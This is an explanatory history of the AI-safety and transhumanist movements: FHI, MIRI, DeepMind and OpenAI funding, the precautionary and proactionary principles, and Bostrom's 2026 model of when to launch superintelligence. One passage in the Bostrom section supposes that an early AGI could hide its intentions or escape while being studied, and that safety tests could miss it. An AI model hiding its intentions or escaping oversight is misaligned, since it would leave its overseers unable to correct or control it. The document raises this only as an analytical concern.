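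Bostrom published the book as *Superintelligence* in 2014, and it became a bestseller. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that it was "the best thing I've seen" on the risk from AI. Much more money followed. In 2015, FHI researchers won $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit distributing a donation from Musk. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018.

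FHI spent some of this on subjects that the Extropians had barely discussed. Allan Dafoe set up a programme on the governance of AI in 2017. It became FHI's largest team and left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent centre. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, who had both spent time at FHI, helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the model for the kind they prefer. Most large language models now depend on this method, but Leike and Christiano did this work at DeepMind and OpenAI, so FHI deserves only part of the credit.

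Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, told Ough that a good part of its research was of low quality and perhaps even harmful to the understanding of global risk. She objected to treating AI, disease and climate change as separate dangers when the same institutions and incentives produce many of them. Seth Baum, who runs another institute on catastrophic risk, thought FHI had supported its public claims with significant research. But he said AI seemed to be developing into many systems, not the single dominant one that Bostrom's paperclip example had led people to expect.

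FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, stopped it from raising money or hiring. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames bureaucracy, and says one small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, wrote that FHI had "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Bostrom told Ough that Oxford said it lacked the capacity to manage FHI. He also said the closure had nothing to do with an offensive email he had sent to the Extropians list in 1996, which became public in 2023.

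FHI never fitted in well with the philosophers around it. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI had persuaded donors, programmers and some politicians to take AI risk seriously, but it had much less success with its own faculty.

### Peter Thiel and the Singularity Summits

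The Singularity Institute had no university behind it and relied on individual donors, beginning with Brian Atkins. In February 2005 it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. That winter Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who ran a hedge fund, agreed to match other people's donations up to $100,000, and in February 2006 he joined the institute's board of advisers, according to Timelines. Tyler Emerson, the institute's director, explained Thiel's support in an email to the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, whose post *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* quotes him as writing that Thiel was "very impressed by our vision and objectives, and especially by Yudkowsky's work". Emerson was raising money at the time, so he had an incentive to say this.

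MIRI's *Top Contributors*, the renamed institute's donor list, credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000. Yudkowsky had estimated in 2000 that $300,000 would keep his project going for three years, so Thiel's money made a great difference to such a small organisation. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, began supporting the institute by 2010, and the list credits him with almost the same amount, including matching funds. Both gave far less than Open Philanthropy, which gave $15.9 million, and Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the Ethereum cryptocurrency, who gave $5.4 million. According to Gizmodo, Thiel later told an audience that the Antichrist would be someone like Yudkowsky. His foundation has not given enough in the past five years to be among the recent donors.

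Thiel also helped to start the Singularity Summit. In April 2006 Yudkowsky sent the press release for the first summit to the Extropians list and urged people to reserve seats quickly (Yudkowsky, 2006, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*). Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program hosted the free, one-day meeting. The co-sponsors included the Singularity Institute, Thiel's hedge fund, the Stanford Transhumanist Association and a website belonging to the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

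Kurzweil gave the keynote. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he had predicted a Singularity from long-running trends in technology, above all the growth of computing power. He expected that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test by holding a conversation that people cannot tell from a human one. He spoke at every Summit from 2006 to 2012. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* names him as a founder of the event alongside Thiel and the institute, but he does not appear on MIRI's list of top donors. His main contribution was probably his reputation and his readership.

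Several speakers, including More, Drexler, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, had known one another since the Extropians' conferences. They appeared with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory and whose team had recently won a $2 million race for driverless cars. The environmentalist Bill McKibben, who wanted limits on such technologies, spoke by video link from Maine. The organisers gave each speaker a question. They asked More whether people's emotional and ethical intelligence would keep up with their growing mental powers, Kurzweil whether the take-off would be gradual or rapid and how humans would stay in control, and Yudkowsky how to shape an intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit.

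Later Summits lasted two days and regularly drew more than 800 people. *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, which covers the first six, shows how the mix of speakers and topics changed. The 2007 speakers included Peter Norvig of Google, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and James Hughes, the critic of the Extropians. Yudkowsky gave a talk called "The Challenge of Friendly AI", and Goertzel gave "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity". None of the fifteen sessions in 2008 was a talk by Yudkowsky or mentioned the safety of AI in its title. In 2011 Yudkowsky spoke about unsolved problems in Friendly AI, and the other speakers included a Russian campaigner for immortality, an expert on regenerative medicine and a former champion of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* whom IBM's Watson computer had beaten.

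The dangers of AI took up a small part of the programme, as they had at the Extropians' conferences ten years earlier. But the Summits brought respected AI researchers to an event that Yudkowsky's institute helped to run, and some of them planned to build a general intelligence themselves.

### The founding of DeepMind

Shane Legg had known people in this circle for years. He had worked at Webmind, Goertzel's AI company, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Shane Legg*. For his doctorate in Switzerland he studied AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, under its inventor, Marcus Hutter. His 2008 thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, won him a research prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute, according to TEDAI's speaker biography *Shane Legg*. That year he also read Yudkowsky's posts and disputed Yudkowsky's strategy in the comments.

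In 2009 Legg met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former designer of computer games, at University College London. They and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of mental work that people can. Few investors would fund that. According to the Millicosm newsletter's review of *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis and DeepMind, they found one when Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. The programme of the August 2010 Summit fits this account, since Legg and Hassabis both gave talks and Legg shared a panel with Yudkowsky and Goertzel.

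Thiel invested in DeepMind partly because hardly anyone else believed in the idea, according to a second *Book review* of Mallaby's history, posted on LessWrong. By late 2012 he had declined to invest more, partly because DeepMind had become too expensive and partly because he thought it had become too mainstream. Tallinn also invested, but later than many accounts suggest. Under the post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he explained that he had missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about one per cent of the company.

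Hassabis spoke at FHI's first AI conference in January 2011, five months after the Summit. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Legg now leads DeepMind's work on technical AGI safety, so the connection brought concern about safety as well as money into the laboratory.

### The founding of OpenAI

For OpenAI, which Altman, Musk and others founded in December 2015, there is more evidence of what the founders read than of who introduced them. By then both Altman and Musk had praised *Superintelligence*, and Musk had given money for safety research. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got him and many others interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but his claims were specific, and the one about DeepMind matches Mallaby's account.

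OpenAI's scientific talent came from outside the transhumanist movement. Altman said in an interview reported by Fortune (2025) that "It's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and recalled that people had been afraid to talk to him about it. Others kept recommending Ilya Sutskever to him, and Altman said he "stalked" Sutskever at a conference. Sutskever had made his name in ordinary academic research on neural networks. He was one of the creators of AlexNet, a program that in 2012 recognised objects in pictures far more accurately than its rivals, and the Extropians had no part in it.

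In 2011 Dario Amodei joined a telephone call in which Tallinn, a supporter of the Singularity Institute, and Holden Karnofsky, a charity evaluator, discussed whether the institute deserved donations. Amodei later led research at OpenAI and then co-founded its rival Anthropic. The call shows that he knew the arguments before either company existed, but not how much they influenced him.

### Whether the warnings helped to start the race

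Critics of AI safety, and some people within it, say that those who warned about powerful AI helped start the race to build it. Part of the claim is well supported. Yudkowsky's introduction led to DeepMind's first important investment, when few others would have considered investing. OpenAI's founders then set it up partly as a counterweight to Google, which by then owned DeepMind. Helping one laboratory therefore gave others a reason to compete, much as Vinge had feared in 1998 when he described two countries racing to build superintelligence.

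The warnings could also have encouraged people to build superintelligence, because anyone who learns that it might take control of the world can also see what its owner might gain. Ough concedes that Altman might have been less aware of AGI's power if Bostrom had described it less vividly.

Before they were introduced to Thiel, Legg and Hassabis had met at a university and were already looking for money, and Legg had been working towards machine intelligence since before DeepMind. Without Thiel's money, they might have found another investor late or given up. AlexNet and the methods that followed would have appeared anyway, and by late 2012 Thiel considered the field mainstream and large companies were investing in neural networks. A delay of a few years at DeepMind would therefore probably not have prevented a race, but it could easily have changed who led it and which companies declared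 AGI as their goal.

People in the field also disagree about whether the change was for the better. Yudkowsky thinks the launch of OpenAI did terrible harm to humanity's chances. Others in the same circles prefer laboratories whose founders at least took the danger seriously, because otherwise companies or governments that had never thought about it would probably be the ones to build AGI. That argument holds only if the founders' concern changed what they did once they were competing. Bostrom told Ough that it was too early to say whether FHI's influence had been good or bad, and compared the question with judging the French Revolution.

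### LessWrong and effective altruism

Many of the people who now worry about AI came to the subject through writing about how to think, and most never read the Extropians list. In November 2006 FHI started *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog on rationality and the future, with Hanson as a leading contributor. It later became Hanson's personal blog. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays there on mistakes in reasoning, including the posts about his own change of mind. He set up the discussion site LessWrong in February 2009 and finished the series that April.

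In 2003 Yudkowsky had told SL4 that he hoped a book on rationality would attract brilliant programmers. The blogs attracted people in a similar way. The Singularity Institute opened a visiting fellows programme in 2009, and many participants had first heard of the institute through LessWrong. Yudkowsky also wrote a fan fiction novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, serialised from 2010 to 2015. By 2013 at least four of the institute's major donors had discovered it through the story. People interested in probability or Harry Potter could now learn about AI risk without having signed up for cryonics.

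Effective altruism drew in people with other motives. In 2009 Ord met Will Crouch (now William MacAskill), a graduate student, to discuss how much people ought to give and to whom. They founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge ten per cent of their income to effective charities. Their case for choosing charities carefully did not depend on transhumanist ideas. Ord had studied programmes to improve health in poor countries and found that some did thousands of times more good than others for the same money, so a donor who chose badly could lose 99 per cent of the possible benefit.

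This way of comparing causes also applies to the risk of extinction. Ord worked at FHI, where Bostrom had argued that even a tiny reduction in existential risk could outweigh almost any other good. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill later cited Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* in their case for longtermism. Ord wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk for general readers, which the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, quoted at the United Nations the next year. The movement also influenced FHI. Sandberg says that FHI began to choose its research topics by asking where its work would make the most difference.

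Effective altruists did not accept the Singularity Institute's case at once. Karnofsky, who had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned its staff in February 2011. In May 2012 he published a long critique on LessWrong, in which he doubted its arguments and its ability to achieve anything. Yet he later helped lead Open Philanthropy, which gave the institute $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million in 2020. Open Philanthropy gave FHI even more, over $20 million by July 2022 according to the EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*, though Oxford's hiring freeze left much of the largest grant unspent.

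Karnofsky's change of view is fairly good evidence that the arguments could persuade a sceptic with no stake in transhumanism. But it does not show that the institute's own research convinced him, because AI had advanced a great deal between 2012 and 2016 and many other people had changed their minds too. The new money also left AI safety dependent on a few very rich people, as it had been in Thiel's time. Sam Bankman-Fried was another large donor to effective altruist causes. When his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in late 2022, millions of customers lost money, and the scandal damaged the reputation of the whole movement, including FHI.

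### How the institute dropped the word "Singularity"

While these new supporters were arriving, the Singularity Institute separated itself from the word in its name. It did so in four steps:

1. In May 2012 it announced that its training in rationality had become a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality.
2. On 6 December 2012 Singularity University, a training company that Kurzweil had co-founded, announced that it had bought the Summit, the institute's brand and the web address singularity.org.
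3. On 30 January 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.
4. In February 2013 it opened a new website at intelligence.org, with its research and research advisers on the home page.

In Singularity University's announcement of the sale (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director in 2011, said that the word "Singularity" had broadened in meaning since 2000. Singularity University taught business leaders about energy, medicine, entrepreneurship and much else under that name. The LessWrong post *The Singularity Wars* reports that Yudkowsky called this "technoyay", and that the university's graduates talked of having been "at Singularity last week". Muehlhauser also wanted the money from the sale to spend on mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists.

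The sale obliged the institute to change its name, and MIRI (2013) said the change was meant to avoid confusion between the two organisations. In a market survey, researchers had told the institute that they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and had warned that an organisation's work can change. MIRI therefore chose a deliberately vague name, like those of the Stanford AI Laboratory or the Santa Fe Institute, and said the new name reflected a move towards technical research.

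Some supporters suspected that the old name had become an embarrassment. The official statements did not mention transhumanism, so they don't settle the question, but the remark about "partisan" names suggests that the institute knew how academics saw it. Michael Anissimov, its media director and a well-known transhumanist writer, left the same month.

The institute's purpose changed much less than its name. The announcement said its mission was still to ensure "that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society". The formal mission statement for 2013 put research and public awareness first but still allowed the institute, "as necessary", to build such an intelligence itself.

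## The dispute over whether delay saves or costs lives

Even after the Singularity Institute changed its name, its researchers and the transhumanists around More wanted much the same future, including an end to ageing. They disagreed about how long people should be willing to wait for it. That argument reached the general public in April 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that humanity should give up some technologies altogether.

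Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, traced his alarm to a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, where he heard Kurzweil say that people would become robots or fuse with them. He then read Moravec's prediction that robots competing in a free market would push the price of matter, energy and space beyond what humans could pay. Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, so that one machine could become many, while a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had also needed rare materials and closely guarded information, but a small group might one day do as much damage with knowledge alone.

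Joy did not think defences would work. Drexler had proposed a shield of nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere, and Joy replied that the shield might attack the biosphere itself. The only realistic alternative he saw was relinquishment, which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the international convention of 1972. He admitted that policing commercial research would require inspections on an unprecedented scale and reduce people's privacy somewhat. The precedent is weaker than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly kept developing biological weapons.

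Joy also addressed the transhumanists' main hope, writing that people should not pursue "near immortality" without considering how much it would raise the risk of extinction.

### The Extropian reply

More answered in May with the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), and sent a press release to the media and the Extropians list. He argued that relinquishment would not work and was morally wrong.

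He thought six billion people would obviously never agree to give up technologies with such large medical and military benefits. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are much easier to detect. If only careful people stopped, the most powerful tools would end up with the reckless, so he wanted open societies to move faster and put more effort into defences.

More's moral objection was that these technologies might relieve the illness and hunger of billions of people. He wrote that, like Joy, he worried about the extinction of human beings, but that he saw it "happening everyday, one by one". He called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity", and predicted that later generations would be horrified by how calmly people had accepted it.

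More accepted that people had to keep working on the problem of "explosively evolving, unfriendly AI", though he thought that AI seemed to get further away with every step towards it. He expected people to avoid a conflict with machines by gradually merging with them. But he wrote that mere survival was not enough, and that even if relinquishment improved humanity's odds, it might still be the wrong choice for those who value knowledge and progress. This goes beyond the argument about ageing, because someone could accept that speed saves lives and still refuse to trade lives for progress.

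That October, Kurzweil took a milder line in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), arguing that the technologies were inevitable and calling for ethical guidelines and oversight. On the Extropians list in early 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that the threats Joy described were "more or less real" but his remedies were unworkable. So at that time More and Yudkowsky were on the same side. Yudkowsky now wants a ban on superintelligence, which is a form of relinquishment, though narrower than Joy's.

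### The proactionary principle

The Extropy Institute took the argument further at its Vital Progress Summit in 2004. The institute's *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004) named two targets. One was *Beyond Therapy*, a report by President George W. Bush's bioethics council on using medicine to enhance people. The other was the precautionary principle, which the institute saw as a rallying point for opponents of biotechnology. Vita-More, who chaired the summit, said she had a right to make her own choice about her future health. The dispute was therefore mainly about medicine, where the person who chooses a treatment also bears most of the risk.

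More used the discussions to write a rival principle. More, in *The Proactionary Principle*, started from the claim that the freedom to innovate is "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity", and set out seven rules:

1. Anyone who proposes to restrict a technology must prove the case for it.
2. People should judge risk by the available science, not by popular perception, and allow for common errors in reasoning.
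3. Known threats to health and the environment come before hypothetical ones.
4. Technological risks deserve the same treatment as natural ones, and the benefits of technology count in full.
5. Decision-makers should estimate what people lose by abandoning a technology, including the risks of whatever replaces it.
6. Restrictions are worth considering only if harm is both reasonably likely and severe, and they should be in proportion to it.
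7. In choosing between restrictions, threats to human and other intelligent life come first, and immediate, more certain and irreversible harms take priority over distant, less certain and passing ones.

Max More revised the text in 2005, when he told the Extropians list that it was the centre of a book he had half written. A later version, the Extropy Institute's *The Proactionary Principle*, includes a rule that decision-makers should set a point at which to review each restriction.

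The precautionary principle has no single wording. Environmentalists, scientists and lawyers who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 stated a strong version. They called for protective measures against threats to health or the environment even where science had not fully established cause and effect. They also put the burden of proof on whoever proposed the activity, whereas Max More put it on whoever wanted to stop it. The Rio Declaration of 1992 is weaker than the Wingspread version, because it covers only serious or irreversible damage and calls only for cost-effective measures.

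More argued that every version of the precautionary principle was biased against progress. He thought its supporters imagined the worst about a new technology but assumed that doing without it was harmless. He said that wide use of the principle in the past would have left people without X-rays, electricity or chlorinated water. His criticism is strongest against a very strict version, under which nobody may introduce a technology until science has proved it harmless. The Rio wording is much closer to his own sixth rule.

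More's seven rules have mixed implications for superintelligence. In 2004 the danger was hypothetical and distant, so the third rule put it behind ordinary diseases. But the seventh rule gives priority to irreversible harms and threats to human life, and extinction is both. The answer therefore depends largely on how likely people think extinction is. The principle also relies on "learning by acting", with compensation and repair when things go wrong, but Bostrom had pointed out in 2002 that nobody can repair a mistake that kills everyone.

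### The argument from ageing

More's "serial extinction" became the basis of the strongest case for developing AI quickly. In Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle*, written when his draft came out, the life-extension blog had already blamed relinquishment for "millions of avoidable deaths from disease and aging". Applied to AI, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Everyone now alive will die, most of them from ageing and the diseases that come with it, unless medicine improves enormously.
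2. Sufficiently advanced AI could prevent those deaths.
3. Delaying that AI therefore costs the lives of people it would have saved.

The first premise is hard to dispute as a description of the past, but medicine might slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom, who largely favours speed, gives an example in a 2026 paper. If doctors became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, people could wait fifty years for a safer superintelligence with the same risk of death they now face in less than ten years.

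Other critics hold what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. He replies that old age seems unattractive because it now brings illness and loneliness, which the cures would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

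More himself has cast some doubt on the second premise. In a conversation reported by the futurist website Turing Church, he doubted that the designs behind present language models would lead to superintelligence or solve ageing in the immediate future. If he is right, a pause in scaling up those models would cause fewer deaths than the argument suggests. Defenders of the argument can answer that today's models are tools for building the next kind of AI.

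A slowdown could also apply to only some kinds of AI. A commenter on *The costs of caution*, a post on the EA Forum, argued that caution about large language models does not conflict with progress in medicine, because much medical AI is a different kind of system. Another participant considered AI systems that do biology extremely dangerous, since one as good at viral genomes as GPT-4 was at language could threaten civilisation. The number of lives lost to a pause depends partly on whether governments can separate the dangerous systems from the ones that design drugs.

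The conclusion also assumes that AI will not kill the people it might have saved, which the premises do not establish. If AI does kill them, delay gives everyone more years. So whether delay costs lives on balance depends on how much danger it removes.

### What a year of delay costs

About 60 million people die each year out of a population of about 8 billion, which is 0.75 per cent. If superintelligence would end all those deaths on the day it arrived, a one-year delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.75 per cent of the people now alive, while extinction would kill all of them. Someone who counts only existing people should therefore accept the delay only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10 per cent to less than about 9.25 per cent.

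Changing one assumption at a time changes the answer considerably:

| Assumption | Cut in risk needed to justify one year's delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The case above | 0.75 |
| AI would prevent only half of the deaths | 0.38 |
| An AI launched today would have an even chance of killing everyone | 0.38 |
| The people who die that year would have gained a quarter as many years as the average person | 0.19 |
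| Extinction is ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive | 0.08 |
| Each year of waiting also brings a 0.25 per cent risk of extinction from something AI would have prevented | 1.00 |

In the third row, greater danger makes it easier to justify waiting. If AI has an even chance of killing everyone, half of the people who die during the delay would probably have died anyway, so the delay causes fewer extra deaths. The fourth row matters if AI would cure diseases without stopping ageing, because most people who die in any year are old and would have had fewer years left than others.

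A lag between the launch and the cures makes little difference. Even if drugs took ten years to reach everyone, launching a year later would still delay them by a year.

Some 7 or 8 per cent of people now alive would die during a ten-year delay, so the delay would have to cut the risk by about as much to save more of them than it lost. After fifty years nearly half of them would be dead. Someone who cares only about existing people could therefore prefer a very dangerous launch now to a safe one in 2076. But someone who gives full weight to future generations, as Bostrom did in his 2003 paper on astronomical waste, would accept the delay for even a tiny cut in risk.

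Nobody knows how much risk a year of safety research would remove. If the risk is 1 per cent, a year's delay would have to remove about three-quarters of it to save lives on balance. If the risk is 20 per cent, removing a thirtieth would be enough. People who think AI is very dangerous therefore have a stronger reason to wait, provided they also think safety research makes progress.

### Bostrom's model of the best time to launch

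Bostrom's (2026) working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence: Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, works this problem out in much more detail. Clark (2026) discussed it in *Import AI 445* on 16 February 2026. Bostrom answers people who compare developing superintelligence to Russian roulette. He thinks a better comparison is a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. The operation may kill the patient, but the disease will if left untreated, and a better surgeon may become available later.

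The comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A patient decides only for themselves, but whoever launches a superintelligence decides for billions of people, many of whom would refuse.

His simplest model compares launching at once with never launching. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and could expect about 1,400 if medicine kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy twenty-year-old. Launching raises life expectancy if the chance of survival multiplied by 1,400 is more than 40, which means the chance of extinction must be below 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

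The 97 per cent figure is so high because the potential gain in the model is so large, and few people would accept that risk. Bostrom notes that few would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. The model also adds up years without regard to who gets them. A launch that killed 97 per cent of humanity and gave each survivor 1,400 years would raise the average to 42 years, so it would be an improvement by the model's measure.

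He then lets the launch wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay, in years, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p* (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

Here *p* is the risk of extinction if the launch happens today, and *r* is the rate at which research reduces it. *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, which he sets at 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best.

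With a starting risk of 20 per cent, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 2 per cent | None |
| 20 per cent | 3.2 years |
| 90 per cent | 1.3 years |

Bostrom found that the best delay was usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk was very high. The longest delays were best when safety progress was moderately fast, because waiting is pointless if progress is slow and soon becomes unnecessary if it is fast.

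That result depends heavily on Bostrom's assumed death rate of 1 in 40 a year, which would mean about 200 million deaths annually, more than three times the real number. He chose the rate to match an average of 40 remaining years of life, but most of those deaths are actually decades away. With the actual rate of 0.75 per cent, the figure in the middle row of the table rises from 3.2 years to about eight and a half. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, Bostrom's simple model makes short delays look deadlier than they are.

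He tried other refinements. Discounting future years by 3 per cent a year makes it better to wait longer, and so does assuming that each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before. If life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now, it is better to launch sooner. These changes usually did not produce very long delays.

Bostrom's most influential assumption is that safety research works best just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. He assumes moderate progress before that point, then a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and finally a slowdown. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for between a few months and a few years once AGI exists. It can even make sense to reach AGI sooner to get to the productive period. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow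 to berth".

Bostrom did not measure these rates of progress, and different assumptions about the danger would lead to different advice. If an early AGI could hide its intentions or escape while researchers studied it, the pause would come at the most dangerous moment, and time beforehand would be worth more. Safety tests help only moderately in his model. He assumes that a system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone would pass each test 80 per cent of the time, so the tests mainly catch systems that are clearly very dangerous. They are also useless if a company intends to launch regardless of the results.

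### Who gains from waiting

Bostrom points out that someone who is old, sick or poor has less to lose and less time to wait, so out of self-interest they should prefer an earlier launch than someone young and comfortable. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, the best launch date comes sooner. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, made a similar point about precaution in general, that people's views on how much to know before acting tend to depend on how the consequences will affect them. Their example was a company that profits from a technology while other people bear most of the pollution. The leaders of an AI company could also gain money and fame from being first, which gives them a reason to hurry that is unrelated to helping the sick.

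Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already found that how much risk to accept depends on whose interests count. In his model, it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and people who cared only about their own survival should accept even more. This worried him because better safety techniques might encourage such people to deploy AGI sooner.

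Bostrom restricted his paper to people now alive and left the interests of future generations for later work. When he introduced the paper on a discussion forum, he added that this work might never get done and that a full answer would have to consider other important factors. He also wrote that the analysis did not support any particular policy by itself. Some readers nevertheless took it as a call for speed. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, headed his summary with the conclusion that "we should go for it". In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called the paper an argument for accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That description fits Bostrom's advice about the years before AGI better than his advice to pause afterwards.

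The paper is less of a reversal than it may seem. As in his 1998 argument with Yudkowsky, Bostrom recommends waiting when a year's delay would greatly improve everyone's chance of survival. The paper favors greater haste because it leaves out future people, who were the main concern of his 2003 paper.

Bostrom also worries that people would carry out a pause badly. It might come too early and discredit a later one, or drive the work into military programmes or less cooperative countries. Computing power might keep growing during the pause, so that progress would be sudden when it ended. A temporary halt might also become permanent. He therefore thinks the least risky pause is one in which the leading developer uses its lead time for safety work, because it ends when a rival catches up. But he admits that nobody could say who was ahead and that any lead was a few months. A worldwide ban could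 last longer and would leave fewer places to evade it, but for the same reasons he fears that it could last forever and require something close to a global police state.

### The debate of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky discussed these questions in an unmoderated online event organised by Humanity+. In *AI and Human Change* (2025), Vita-More had invited people to hear "four longtime friends with different views" and wrote that the aim was not to reach consensus. The fullest account is Stellar Moments' unsigned summary, *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), which agrees with Mindplex's report on the main points.

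Yudkowsky argued that superintelligence will kill everyone if people build it by any method that leaves its workings opaque, including the methods behind current language models. He said even a transparent design might not be enough, because people had handled the present technology so badly. When Vita-More asked about countries that might cheat on a ban, he described a case in which the United States and China agree to one and North Korea breaks it. The two powers would then bomb North Korea's data centres with conventional weapons, because they would fear AI more than nuclear war.

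More did not claim that the risk was zero, but he repeated that everyone is dying of ageing and that blocking an AI able to stop it would also lead to deaths. He also argued that only a worldwide authoritarian government could prevent AI development, and that such a government would be an existential threat to human freedom. He found the story in Yudkowsky's book compelling but did not think it proved anything. He saw no reason why many AIs with different training and starting points should all turn against people.

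Yudkowsky argued against putting hope in AIs with a mixture of goals. He said an AI with a thousand objectives, none of them friendly to people, would look the same to its victims as an AI with only one. He noted that Bill Gates wants many things, but giving a particular stranger a billion dollars is not one of them.

Sandberg took a middle position. He compared safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but together might stop most dangers. He accepted that the slices would eventually fail and said the practical question was how many slices people could stack. He thought that nuclear weapons need control from above, that antivirus companies and friendly hackers keep computer viruses in check without it, and that AI may fall somewhere in between. He also thought a treaty was less fanciful than it sounded, because dull technical agreements strongly affect how states behave.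 But AI keeps getting smaller and more efficient, which makes it harder to monitor than uranium enrichment.

Vita-More wanted people to cooperate and merge with machines. She proposed "bilateral alignment", in which people also give some weight to the preferences that AI systems express, whether or not the systems are conscious. She objects on the website of her Human+ AI Project that thought experiments such as the paperclip maximiser assume rigid goals and leave out the feedback and oversight that shape real systems. Her criticism partly answers the fear of a machine with one fixed aim, but not Yudkowsky's main worry, that people might be unable to tell whether the oversight had worked.

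The four came closest to agreement on making minds more intelligent without building an AI from scratch. Sandberg has long favoured uploading, which would start with human minds and values. Yudkowsky was open to the idea and imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads who would change one member of the group at a time and check the results. He also had some hope of making living people more intelligent, since many people are already friendly and others can judge whether the change has worked. According to Mindplex, however, he remained sceptical about merging with AI.

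Yudkowsky said that the four had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". That is true of his own position. If the chance of extinction is 99 per cent, Bostrom's simplest model gives people an average of 14 more years if they launch and 40 if they never do, so even someone who cares only about people now alive should refuse to launch. If the risk is 1 per cent, the decision also depends on values. Someone who cares only about people now alive would launch almost at once, while someone who cares equally about future generations would still wait if another year made the launch even slightly safer.

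## The dispute over how fast AI would advance and who should control it

Whether someone puts the risk of extinction nearer 1 or 99 per cent depends a good deal on how fast they expect the take-off from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence to be. A take-off lasting many years would give people time to correct mistakes and rival companies time to catch up with the leader. If it took days or weeks, the first project to reach superintelligence might become more powerful than everyone else combined.

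The speed of AI progress affects who might control it, because a head start gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. Suppose two companies progress at the same rate, with one six months ahead. If AI doubles on some measure of ability every six months, the leader's AI is always twice as good as its rival's. If it doubles every week, the leader is 26 doublings ahead, and its AI is about 67 million times as good. The rival can narrow the gap by copying, so the outcome also depends on how easily ideas spread.

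### The company that improved its own tools

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the *Overcoming Bias* blog about how fast AI would advance. The institute later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI rapidly improving its own abilities.

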